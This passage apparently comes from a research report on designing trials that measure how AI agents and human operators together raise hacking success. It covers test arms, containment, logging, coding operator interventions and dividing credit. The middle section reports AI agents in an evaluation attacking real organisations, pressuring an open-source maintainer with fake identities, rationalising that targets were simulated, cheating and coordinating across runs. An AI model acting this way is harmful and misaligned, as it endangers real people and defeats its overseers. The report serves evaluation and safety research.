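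The design needs many participants. With 40 people in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval for the 25-point interaction would run from about −3 to 53. A trial with 160 people could therefore miss an interaction that large.

Adding autonomous runs with basic tools and with full tools costs little by comparison. It would show whether better tools can replace some of the operator's help, such as supplying a blocked file, as one operator did at the university contest.

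### When to test products as people use them

Giving both arms the same tools can make either arm unrealistic. Few beginners who ask a chatbot about hacking have a computer full of security software, and an agent stripped down to match a plain chatbot is also artificial. If the study aims to predict what happens when a company releases a product, participants should get the product as sold, with its default tools, usage limits and safeguards.

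This objection is right about release decisions. Testing a version that novices will never have doesn't help a developer estimate how many more novices could complete an attack after a launch. The drawback of testing whole products is that nobody can tell which part mattered, and the result may no longer hold after the next update.

Giving each arm the same tools is better for decisions about a single feature, such as whether to let a model give advice but not run commands. A chat arm with full tools also represents an attacker who loses access to the agent but keeps the computer it ran on.

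A study can answer both questions with three of the four groups. In the invented example, the chatbot as sold scores 20%, the same chatbot on the agent's machine scores 30%, and the agent as sold scores 70%. The total gain is 50 points, of which 10 come from the machine and 40 from letting the agent carry out the work on that machine. This design is probably the best choice for most trials because it needs a quarter fewer participants than the full design, though it can't show how the agent would do with basic tools.

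### Why agents should not have a person's internet access

AISI used to give agents open internet access in its hacking tests because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents with this access began to target real people and organisations in July 2026 while working on a simulated network.

To compare two cyber ranges, AISI ran seven models 122 times in all, with the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

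In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. A maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody had been watching the runs as they happened, unlike in the ARTEMIS study, where researchers did. The agents did not have to break out of their test environment, because AISI had given them internet access.

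Errors in the task made the agents' misbehavior worse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. The agents were also not told to leave real people alone. But agents misbehaved even in runs where they had everything they needed, so correct instructions would not have been enough to prevent it.

The incident also damaged the measurements. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind, so those runs were no longer independent. Sperisen and colleagues reported a milder version of the problem in RAND's re-test, where one model built on another's progress. Open access can also let an agent look up a published solution, and agents do take shortcuts. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its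 cyber capability evaluations.

### Containing the agents in a study

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test, and AISI also plans to check that every task can be solved by the intended route.

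Telling the agent to behave is a weak substitute for such controls. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. The model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

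Researchers also need to check that the barriers work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic missed one of these cases in its first search of about 141,000 records. A simple precaution is to have a script try to reach an outside address before each run, and to cancel the run if it connects.

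Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that a fictional business in one of the company's tests turned out to share its name with a real internet domain. An agent with a working internet connection could then attack a real company while following its instructions. Test designers can avoid this by using domain endings that internet standards reserve for testing and examples.

A trial with human participants could reasonably cut the test network off from the internet and put local copies of software and documentation inside it. Every arm, including the unaided one, would use a search tool limited to a stored copy of the web. This makes the unaided arm slightly less realistic, but the alternatives distort the comparison more. If people could search the live web and agents could not, the agents would be at a disadvantage, and the operators' contribution would look too large because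 they could pass on facts the agents had no way to find.

Equal permissions do no harm within the test network. The agent can have full control of its own machine, as a participant in the chat arm does. Researchers should restore the network before each run and give agents no place to leave messages for one another.

The operator should not also be the safety monitor. Operators want the attack to succeed, novices may not recognise when an action reaches outside the test network, and people who approve many commands tend to stop reading them. A separate person or program should watch every run and be able to cut the connection. All agent arms need the same monitor and the same rules for stopping a run, since a stricter monitor in one arm would lower that arm's success rate.

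Researchers should also decide in advance how to score a run that the monitor stops. Counting it as a failure is the safest default, because excluding such runs would inflate the success rate of an agent that often breaks the rules. Researchers should report the number of stopped runs separately, since a real attacker would have no monitor and some of those runs might have succeeded.

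## Recording and classifying what operators do

Two operators can follow the same supervision rule and succeed equally often, yet contribute very different things. One might type "keep going" whenever the agent stops, while the other reads the agent's output, notices an error about the network and tells the agent where to look. To tell these operators apart, researchers need a full record of each run and a fixed way of labelling what each person did.

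After their chatbot trial, Aguirre and colleagues recommended that researchers develop tools to collect and analyse uplift data. In a trial where operators direct agents, these tools have to record both the conversation and anything the operator does outside it, such as editing the agent's files, running commands herself or looking something up in another window.

### What to store

| Record | What to store | What it helps establish |
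|---|---|---|
| Run details | Participant code, arm, supervision level, task, model and scaffold versions | Which runs are comparable |
| Messages | Full text, sender, time and attached files | What the operator told the agent |
| Agent actions | The command the agent proposed, the one that ran, and its full output | What the agent did by itself |
| Approvals and refusals | What the screen showed, the answer and the time taken | Whether the operator could have reviewed the request |
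| Edits | Text or files before and after each change | Which parts came from the operator |
| Manual commands | Everything typed in the operator's own terminal, with output | Steps the agent didn't carry out |
| Work outside the tool | Web pages, notes and any other AI system | Where the operator's ideas came from |
| Screen capture | Video of the whole session | Reading, hesitation and gaps in the other records |
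| Environment snapshots | Copies of the agent's machine and the target at the start, at each intervention and at the end | Whether a claimed result was true |
| Outcome | Every submitted answer, and why the run ended | Success or failure |

All these records need timestamps from the same clock. Some useful measures are gaps of a few seconds between an agent's output and the operator's response, and they would be meaningless if the terminal log ran 30 seconds behind the chat log.

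Researchers should record both the action the agent proposed and the action that was executed, because an operator may change a command before it runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, recommends this for machines that people sometimes take over, and also recommends recording what prompted each takeover. It treats a task as assisted if a person stepped in at any point, even if the machine finished alone. Software can collect much of this information automatically. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype coding agent that records users' edits to its proposals, their approvals and rejections, and their corrections to its plans.

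Ordinary session logs omit some of what operators do and some sessions entirely. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers used coding agents. The logs contain the prompts, replies and agent actions, but they don't record how long developers spent reading the output or planning their next instruction. They also miss sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent produced. The recorded sessions had an average success rating of 73 out of 100. If 20% of all sessions were abandoned failures, the true average would be about 59. A trial can avoid losing abandoned sessions by saving each record to the researchers' server during the run.

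Asking people afterwards what they did is a poor substitute for recording it. In their study of one beginner, Schachner and Wachter asked the comparison group how many hours and failed attempts each challenge had taken, and used the midpoint when someone gave a range of hours. Such answers can give a rough idea of effort, but they don't contain enough detail to reconstruct an operator's decisions.

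Screen capture is the most intrusive record, so participants should use computers that the researchers provide and know exactly what the software records. Baumann and colleagues removed personal details and passwords from their data before releasing it. A hacking study would also need to restrict access to the full logs, since they contain working attacks.

### Eight kinds of intervention

An intervention is anything an operator does during a run that changes the agent's information, permissions or next actions. This is broader than the definition in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), which covers only temporary, unplanned changes to an automated process. That definition would exclude an operator's answer at a planned approval gate. A trial should record these answers but count them separately from interventions the operator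 initiated.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a goal | Gives the agent a new objective or changes its scope | She tells it to go after the file server instead of the mail server |
| Supplying knowledge | Gives the agent a fact, file or explanation that it lacks | She explains that the company puts dates in its backup names |
| Correcting a plan | Changes the agent's approach to the same goal | She tells it to read a program's code instead of trying to open the program |
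| Approving | Allows an action that the agent has proposed | She clicks "yes" at a gate |
| Refusing | Blocks an action that the agent has proposed | She rejects a plan to delete files |
| Restarting a stuck process | Gets a frozen or idle agent moving without telling it anything new | She types "keep going" |
| Checking a claimed result | Tests the agent's claim, or asks the agent to test it | She compares a flag with the format in the contest rules |
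| Taking over | Carries out a step of the attack herself | She logs in to a machine and copies the file |

Coders, the people who label the logs, should apply every code that fits, because an operator can refuse an action and correct the plan in the same message. They should not know whether the run succeeded, because a vague remark looks much more like expert knowledge when the coder knows that the agent found the flag two minutes later.

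No supervision level that uses an agent allows the operator to take over part of the attack. Some operators will do it anyway, so coders need a label for these takeovers, and the researchers should also record them as breaches of the rules.

The record of each intervention should also include its trigger, meaning whatever prompted it. *FLUID* (2026), which covers people guiding others through practical tasks, links each instructor's intervention to the remark, action or state that came before it. In a hacking trial, the trigger might be a question from the agent, an error, a claimed result or a long silence. Triggers can reveal patterns that the interventions alone would not. In Baumann and colleagues' data, presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of the agent's actions but was its last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Users evidently like to step in just before a plan goes into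 effect.

### Separating mechanical from substantive help

Operator help is mechanical if it only keeps a run going, and substantive if it adds judgement about the target or the attack. A workable test is whether a script written before the run could have done the same thing. A script could type "keep going" or restart a process after ten minutes without output, but it couldn't recognize that a string looks wrong for this particular competition.

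The number of human interventions a study reports can change noticeably depending on whether it counts mechanical help. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), AI agents translated six programs into another programming language, taking 28 to 90 hours for each, and asked a person for help when they got stuck. The paper counts 29 interventions, including three restarts after technical failures but excluding four other small repairs, such as restarting a hung agent. The total would be 26 without any mechanical help and 33 with all of it. A separate AI agent also answered 96 of the 125 requests for help on the user's behalf. With a simpler scaffold, a person might have had to answer all 125.

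Seventeen of the 29 interventions clarified the task or the working rules, for example by explaining that every test had to pass. Better instructions could have included most of this, but writing them would have required knowing what the agents would misunderstand. In a hacking trial, an intervention that repeats something from the task text should count as mechanical, and one that adds something new should count as supplying knowledge.

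Files that operators supply need a similar rule. At the university contest in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, an operator supplied a word list after a firewall blocked its download. This help counts as mechanical if the agent had already chosen the list, but substantive if the operator worked out which list the agent needed.

Restarts can also involve some judgement, since the operator has to decide whether a process is hung or just slow. A timer could make the same decision, though less accurately, so coders should label a plain restart as mechanical. If the operator also tells the agent to try a different tool, coders should record that as a second intervention, a correction to the plan.

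"Are you sure?" is harder to classify. A script could ask it after every claimed result, but an operator who asks only when the answer looks wrong is giving the agent information through her timing, which a script could not do. Coders can't tell from a single message whether the operator is asking routinely or selectively. They should label such cases "unclear", and the study should report its results twice, once counting the unclear cases as mechanical and once counting them as substantive.

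Approvals raise the same difficulty because a careful approval and a careless one look identical in a log. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who found supervision more demanding were also more likely to agree that they approved code they didn't fully understand. Coders classifying approvals shouldn't guess what an operator was thinking, so they can count an approval as mechanical unless the record shows a check, such as the operator opening the file that the agent wants to change.

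### A short session, coded line by line

In this invented session, an operator with free supervision directs an agent on the bakery task, in which a backup of the website contains both the flag and a decoy.

| Minute | What happens | Code | Type of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts from the standard task text | None | |
| 6 | The agent asks whether to continue, and she says yes | Approving | Mechanical |
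| 20 | A scan has been frozen for ten minutes, and she restarts it | Restarting | Mechanical |
| 22 | The agent stops early, and she types "keep going" | Restarting | Mechanical |
| 31 | The agent presents the decoy, and she compares it with the contest rules and tells the agent that the format is wrong | Checking a claimed result | Substantive |
| 33 | The agent proposes guessing passwords for the login page, and she refuses | Refusing | Substantive |
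| 33 | In the same message, she tells it to search the rest of the backup | Correcting a plan | Substantive |
| 34–41 | She watches the agent search and types nothing | None | |
| 42 | The agent finds another string with the right format, and she lets it submit | Approving | Mechanical |

The first operator made seven interventions, four mechanical and three substantive. A second operator might send one message that names the backup folder, identifies the right file and warns the agent about the decoy. That message would count as one or two interventions, depending on the counting rule, but it would leave the agent with almost nothing to discover.

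A count also leaves out the seven minutes in which the first operator decided to let the agent work. Interrupting its slow but sensible search would have raised her count and might have made the result worse. An operator who went to lunch during those minutes would have the same count. Only the screen capture would distinguish the two, and even that can't prove that someone was paying attention.

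*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) offers alternatives to a simple count. It divides the number of steps the human took by the number the agent took, and also measures when people intervened and how often they handed control back. These measures work well for takeovers, but the first would be zero in the bakery session because the operator gave only advice and permission. Researchers should report interventions by kind, along with the operator's total working time, rather than reduce them to one number.

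Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean a better agent either. On the largest program in the translation study, one version of the system ran without human intervention, gave up and passed 11 of 83 tests. Another version, which split the job into stages, needed 11 interventions and passed all 83. The stages may explain much of that improvement, but ranking the two versions by fewest interventions would still put the worse one first.

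These codes don't show whether an intervention caused the success. The agent might have rejected the decoy on its own a minute later, and finding out requires more runs from the same starting point.

### The William & Mary and IBM study

Researchers at IBM and William & Mary, an American university, classified how people used the AI assistant in the 24-hour university contest. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered a CTF before.

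The researchers built a chat assistant called CTFriend, which gave participants access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5 and recorded every message. They collected 2,299 messages in 168 chat logs from 38 participants. Participants still submitted the flags themselves, so the study is evidence about a chat arm, though its methods would also suit a directed-agent arm.

One trained coder then labelled the logs. The coder began with categories from the study's survey and from published lists of AI errors and prompting techniques, and added new ones until 50 consecutive user messages required no more. After testing the definitions on 40 logs, the coder froze the list at 72 codes and subcodes. The work took more than 170 hours and produced 9,312 labels. Some codes applied to single messages and others to an "episode", meaning all the work on one task the user set.

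Participants used the AI differently from how they had expected. Before the contest, 80% thought they would work by trial and error, 61% expected to refine solutions with the AI, and 63% expected to ask it to confirm their own ideas. In the logs, the most common pattern was delegation, at 38%. Refining solutions, seeking confirmation and rejecting suggestions averaged only 16%.

The delegation figure is based on a broad definition, under which a participant delegated a full challenge if she pasted it into the chat and asked the AI to solve it or to develop a strategy for solving it. Someone who asked "how can I do this?" could count as delegating even if she then carried out every step by hand. A trial that compares a chatbot with an agent needs separate codes for asking for a strategy and handing over the execution.

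The median of 23 seconds between a suggested command and its returned output includes the time the command took to run, so participants spent less time than that reading the suggestion. But the measure covers only output that people pasted back into the chat, so it excludes cases where a participant thought about a suggestion for ten minutes and then did something else.

The study's rejection rate of less than 1% is harder to interpret, because its codebook lists 23 rejections alongside 339 suggested commands and 181 pieces of generated code, which is about 4% of 520 suggestions. Both figures could be right, because the study usually reports the median of participants' individual rates, which would be low if most people never rejected anything. Rejection was rare by either measure. Future studies should publish the numerator and denominator with each percentage.

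The coder also could not determine many results from the chat logs. There were 212 successful tasks, 230 failures and 221 tasks with no clear result. Leaving out the unclear cases gives a success rate of 48%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 65%. Environment snapshots and a record of every submitted answer would have settled most of these cases.

Averages over the whole contest also hide changes in how people worked, so two teams with the same overall delegation rate could have followed opposite strategies. Lower-scoring teams gave the AI larger and vaguer tasks as time went on. Higher-scoring teams often handed over whole challenges at first and broke the remaining ones into smaller parts later. The researchers suggest that these stronger teams were collecting the easy points first.

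### How autonomous agents did at the same contest

The autonomous runs used four agent scaffolds, each with the three Claude models that participants could use. Every attempt had a spending limit. The table gives the number of challenges solved out of 17.

| Scaffold | Solved with Sonnet 4.5 | Solved with Opus 4.1 | Solved with Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
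| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best agent ran for roughly four hours and cost about $95 to reach its second-place score of 4,900 points. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,600, which would have tied for third. These results date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would presumably do better.

The two general-purpose scaffolds beat the two designed for CTFs. The general-purpose scaffolds could install programs and type commands directly, whereas the CTF scaffolds relied on a fixed or custom set of tools. The NYU agent, for example, had a network tool that couldn't hold an interactive session with a website, and it solved neither web challenge. A better scaffold made little difference with Haiku 3.5, the weakest model.

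The comparison probably overstates the effect of scaffold design. The scaffolds ran on different computers, the proprietary agent's own developers ran it, and the Claude Code results come from the best of six prompts. But the gap between 12 solves and 3 with the same model is probably too large for these differences to explain fully.

The scaffold affects what kind of help an operator has to give, which matters when classifying that help. The person who wrote the challenges read nine failed runs. In some, the agent had the right idea but lacked a working tool or sufficient access to the machine. In others, it kept rewriting the same wrong solution. An operator could solve the first problem with mechanical help, such as installing a program, but the second needs someone to recognise that the idea is wrong. If researchers used a poor scaffold and counted all help together, they could mistake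 installing missing software for human skill.

### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people label the same log differently, the results depend on who did the coding. The simplest check is the share of labels on which they agree, but some agreement would happen even if they were guessing. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

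Suppose two coders label 100 interventions as mechanical or substantive.

| Invented counts | Coder B: mechanical | Coder B: substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: mechanical | 50 | 10 |
| Coder A: substantive | 10 | 30 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100. Each uses "mechanical" 60% of the time, so by chance both would choose it in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and both would choose "substantive" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Chance agreement is therefore 52%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. Kappa is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Researchers often call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", although the label is only a convention.

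Kappa can be low even when coders agree most of the time. Suppose both coders call 85 of the 100 interventions mechanical and 5 substantive, and they disagree about the other 10, five in each direction. Raw agreement rises to 90%, but chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.44. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting several measures together for this reason. Here the low kappa is a useful warning, because the coders agreed on only 5 of the 15 interventions that at least one of them called substantive, and those are the most important ones to classify correctly in a study of operators.

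Trained coders can do better than this on similar material. Baumann and colleagues had two people label developers' messages as a correction, a rejection, a report of a failure, or none of these. After refining the definitions together on ten examples, the two agreed on 80 of 90 messages (kappa 0.83). In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), a study of students' conversations with an AI, two coders reached kappas of 0.70 to 0.78 on three sets of codes. They first needed long discussions of borderline cases, such as how to tell a confused student from a frustrated one who just wanted the answer.

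The William & Mary and IBM study had one coder, who relabelled 50 randomly chosen logs 21 days later without seeing the earlier labels. Positive agreement between the two rounds, which ignores cases where a code was absent both times, was 0.74 for the codes that the findings relied on. If the coder had used a code 100 times in each round, about 74 of those uses would have matched.

This is reasonable evidence that the coder was fairly consistent, but the researchers acknowledge that their test doesn't measure correctness. If the coder treated every request for a strategy as delegation in both rounds, agreement would be perfect, and a reader might still object to the label. The researchers understandably used one expert because the logs were so technical, but a second expert could have coded a sample. Coding took about an hour per log, so 30 logs would have needed roughly 30 more hours plus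 training.

I would expect the broad finding about delegation to survive such a check, since 38% is well above 16%.

### Using AI models as coders

AI models can label logs quickly and cheaply, but less reliably than the agreement between trained people would suggest. Baumann and colleagues tested several models on the same four-way choice between correction, rejection, failure report and none. The best model matched the humans' final labels 74% of the time. They used a cheaper one that matched 67% of the time, or 79% when it only had to decide whether the user was pushing back. Their estimate that users push back after about 46% of prompts relies on that cheaper model, and they warn readers not to take its labels at face value.

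Errors like these can hide real differences between groups. Suppose 10% of novices' interventions and 30% of experts' interventions are substantive, and an AI coder labels each type correctly 80% of the time. In every 100 novice interventions, it would correctly label 8 of the 10 substantive ones but also mislabel 18 of the 90 mechanical ones as substantive, giving a measured rate of 26%. The measured rate for experts would be 38%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 20 percentage points to 12, and the novices' measured rate would be more than twice their true rate.

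Agreement varies widely between tasks. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) cites kappas from 0.46 to 1.0 in studies where models applied a fixed set of codes. Typical mistakes include losing track of meaning across a long conversation and confusing hypothetical events with real ones. A model could easily make both mistakes when coding a hacking log. For example, if an operator asks what would happen if the agent attacked the mail server, the model might code the question as an order to attack.

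A second AI model is a weak check on the first model's labels. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), two models applied the same definitions to a sample of posts and reached a kappa of only 0.37 on the study's main combined code. Even high agreement would have been limited evidence of accuracy, because two models can make the same mistakes. CSAW's organisers had people check the AI's labels instead, but they checked a sample of only 15 conversations, which leaves a lot of uncertainty.

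*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) divides the work better. Two people coded about 36% of the selected messages, reached a kappa of 0.85 and resolved their disagreements. A model then labelled the rest, and the researchers measured its accuracy on the messages that people had coded. In a hacking trial, the human-coded sample should include messages from every arm and skill level, because a model might label an expert's detailed instructions more accurately than a novice's short ones. When human and AI labels differ, the human label can be wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an independent expert judges such disagreements without knowing where each label came from, which would suit the borderline cases here.

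Most trials probably don't need an AI to code the interventions. If 120 operators make ten interventions each and a coder spends three minutes on each one, the full set takes 60 hours, so two people could each code all of it in less than two working weeks. AI models would be more useful for searching the agents' much longer records for things people might miss, such as an edited file or a hint in an attachment. A human coder would then check whatever the models find.

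## Dividing credit between operator and agent

A coded log records what an operator did, but not how much difference it made. When an operator and an agent complete an attack together, "who did it?" could mean who carried out most of the actions, whose involvement caused the success, or who is responsible. These questions can have different answers for the same attack.

### Actions, causes and responsibility

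Suppose an agent carries out 400 commands and its operator sends one message, telling it that the target company's old file server still accepts logins. The operator took one of the 401 actions, or about 0.25%. If the agent's chance of success from that point was 10% without the message and 80% with it, the message added 70 percentage points.

Single actions have had effects this large in experiments. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restored failed runs by agents doing simulated office work, replaced one action, and let the same agent continue. One 44-step run failed because of a faulty email to a customer near the end. With the agent's original email, one of five continuations succeeded. Seven AI models each proposed a replacement email, and all five continuations succeeded with each replacement. Another model instead changed a refund one step earlier, and all five continuations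 failed, although three of five had succeeded with the original refund.

Each party's share of the actions is weak evidence of what would have happened without the other. The same is true of Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in one hacking campaign. The share also depends on what researchers count. In a quarter of the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, people wrote all the code that was finally saved, so the agent's share of the lines was zero even though it had helped with tasks such as debugging and explaining existing code.

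*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) instead traces who shaped the goals of a collaboration. This method would credit an operator whose only input was choosing the file server over the mail server. It describes her role better, but it still doesn't measure how much her choice changed the result.

The last action before a success may not be the important one. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction, decides to obey it, and then issues a refund. The refund command only carries out a decision the agent has already made. In a hacking trial, an operator's approval of the final command could similarly look decisive just because it came last.

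Responsibility depends on rules as well as causes. Under the law of armed conflict, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026) explain in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* how the Red Cross's guidance applies this rule. A lookout in an ambush takes a direct part even if the attackers could have managed without one, but someone who produces weapons generally doesn't, even if the attack would be impossible without them.

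Saito and her co-authors argue that the guidance would treat a civilian who sets up an autonomous hacking system and leaves it to work as an indirect participant. They think this conflicts with the law's purpose. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues more generally that records of who contributed what can inform decisions about accountability but can't settle them. A trial can measure actions and causal contributions, but even a large share of either by the agent doesn't excuse the person who started the agent.

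### Splitting a success rate with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a standard way to divide a joint result between contributors. It takes every order in which they could have joined, works out how much each one adds on joining, and averages the results. An operator and an agent can join in only two orders, so the formula is short:

operator's credit = ½ × (operator alone − neither) + ½ × (both − agent alone)

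agent's credit = ½ × (agent alone − neither) + ½ × (both − operator alone)

The success rate for "neither" is zero here because an attack that nobody starts can't succeed. The other rates come from the unaided, autonomous and directed-agent arms of the invented trial.

| Pair | Operator alone | Agent alone | Both | Operator's credit | Agent's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice and agent | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.10 | ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.60 |
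| Expert and agent | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 | ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.375 | ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.35 = 0.475 |

The two credits add up to the pair's success rate. Novices get 14% of the total and experts get 44%.

When a novice works with the agent, the order of joining makes no difference, because their separate rates of 10% and 60% add up to the 70% they reach together. The expert's and the agent's separate rates add up to 110%, but together they reach only 85%. The formula subtracts half of that 25-point overlap from each separate rate.

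The expert's credit of 37.5 points is larger than the operator contribution of 25 points because the Shapley value also gives her part of the credit for successes the agent would have had without her. The success rate would fall by 25 points without the expert and by 35 without the agent, so Shapley credit doesn't predict the effect of removing either one.

### What the formula assumes

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions set out in *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026). The rule must hand out all the credit, give none to a contributor who never changes the result, and give equal credit to contributors who add the same amount in every combination. It must also be additive, so that the credit for two results taken together equals the sum of the credits for each. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider additivity harder to defend than the first two conditions, because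 one result may depend on another.

Researchers also have to decide what happens when a contributor is absent. *MACIE* (2025), a framework for explaining the behaviour of groups of AI agents, has absent agents follow a stated baseline policy. In a hacking trial, a person without the agent might have a chatbot or no AI at all. Experts with a chatbot score 65% in the invented trial. Using that figure instead of 50% raises the expert's credit to 0.45 and lowers the agent's to 0.40. The expert now gets the larger share, even though her work with the agent hasn't changed.

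Credit can be negative. If novices score 10% unaided, the agent scores 60% alone and the two together score only 45%, the novice's credit is −0.025 and the agent's is 0.475, more than the pair's 0.45. Doron-Arad and Mossel's model excludes such cases by assuming that an extra contributor never makes the result worse, but that assumption is unsafe for operators.

The "agent alone" figure also includes human work. Someone wrote the task text, chose the tools and built the scaffold, which made a large difference at the university contest in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*.

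Suppose an engineer's tuning of the scaffold raised the agent's solo success rate from 40% to 60%, and its success rate with an expert operator from 75% to 85%. If the engineer counts as a third contributor, the Shapley value averages each contributor's marginal effect over the six orders in which the three could join. The expert and the untuned agent each get about 0.39, and the engineer gets 0.07. The agent's lead over the expert disappears because part of it came from the engineer's tuning. Researchers can't list everyone who contributed to a model and its tools, but they should state whose work they count as the agent's.

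Fair credit can also create bad incentives. Suppose an operator can choose between a route on which the agent succeeds 90% of the time without her help and one that depends entirely on her knowledge and succeeds 10% of the time. She would get more credit for choosing the worse route, because her credit there is 0.10 rather than zero. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that this problem affects every rule that distributes all the credit, gives none to people who add nothing, and satisfies additivity or a weaker version of it. Trials therefore shouldn't pay or rank operators by their share of the credit.

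### Why runs with more help can succeed less often

The Shapley value divides the average result of a whole arm, so it doesn't show which interventions helped. Because operators tend to step in when a run is going badly, comparing runs that had interventions with runs that had none can make useful help look harmful.

Suppose operators direct 200 runs. The agent never gets stuck in 100 of them, and nobody intervenes. It gets stuck in the other 100, and operators intervene in 80 of those.

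| Invented results | No intervention | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Agent never stuck | 90 of 100 succeed (90%) | No runs |
| Agent stuck | 4 of 20 succeed (20%) | 40 of 80 succeed (50%) |
| All runs | 94 of 120 succeed (78%) | 40 of 80 succeed (50%) |

Over all the runs, success is 28 points lower where operators intervened. Among runs where the agent got stuck, it is 30 points higher.

Counting interventions produces the same illusion. Suppose an agent gets past each obstacle 20% of the time alone and 70% of the time with help, and the operator helps once at every obstacle. Runs with one obstacle succeed 70% of the time, runs with two 49%, and runs with three 34%. The success rate falls as the number of interventions rises, even though each intervention raises the agent's chance of passing an obstacle by 50 percentage points.

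Operators often seem to step in when the agent is failing. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* reports that people often intervened after the agent had made a mistake, become stuck or started repeating itself. They also intervened for other reasons, such as to state a preference they had left out of the original request.

Education researchers have met the same difficulty. Beck, Chang and colleagues (2008), in *Does help help?*, analysed the help that a tutoring system gave students. Help appeared to hurt learning under two methods of analysis, but under a third it appeared to improve both long-term learning and work on the current problem. Beck and colleagues developed the third method and think it is the strongest. Their results show at least that the choice of analysis can reverse the answer.

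Matching runs more closely solves only part of the problem. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of coding agents, compares successful and failed runs by one agent across tasks and by different agents on the same task. The first comparison mixes the effects of the agent's behaviour with those of task difficulty, and the second mixes them with differences between the agents. A trial can repeat the same task with the same agent, but one run may still get stuck where another doesn't. Even among stuck runs, an operator may help only when she thinks the run can be saved, which makes her help look more effective than it is.

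Reading the logs more carefully doesn't solve this problem either. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that labeling a finished transcript can't separate what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. Canale and Soulis also found that a model's agreement with other models about where a run went wrong was a poor guide to whether it could fix the run. Of the 13 models tested, GPT-6 Astra was the most reliable at choosing the step that other models blamed most often, but it ranked eighth at proposing actions that rescued the run.

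### Replaying a run from a snapshot

Researchers can test the effect of an operator's intervention directly by returning to the moment before it and letting the agent continue both with and without the intervention.

1. Save the whole state of the run just before the operator's message reaches the agent. This includes the agent's machine, the target network, the conversation, the remaining budget and the state of any random-number generators.
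2. Restore the state many times, and check that the copies behave like the original run.
3. Deliver the operator's message in some copies, a neutral message such as "keep going" in others, and no message in the rest.
4. Let the same agent continue alone in every copy, with the same remaining budget.
5. Compare the success rates.

For the message about the old file server, 60 continuations might turn out like this.

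| What the agent receives (invented) | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| "Keep going" | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| The operator's message | 16 of 20 | 80% |

The message added 70 points. About 20 of these might have come from any prompt to continue, and the other 50 from what the operator knew. The 95% confidence interval for the 50-point difference runs from about 23 to 77, so the message almost certainly helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The 20-point difference could easily be due to chance.

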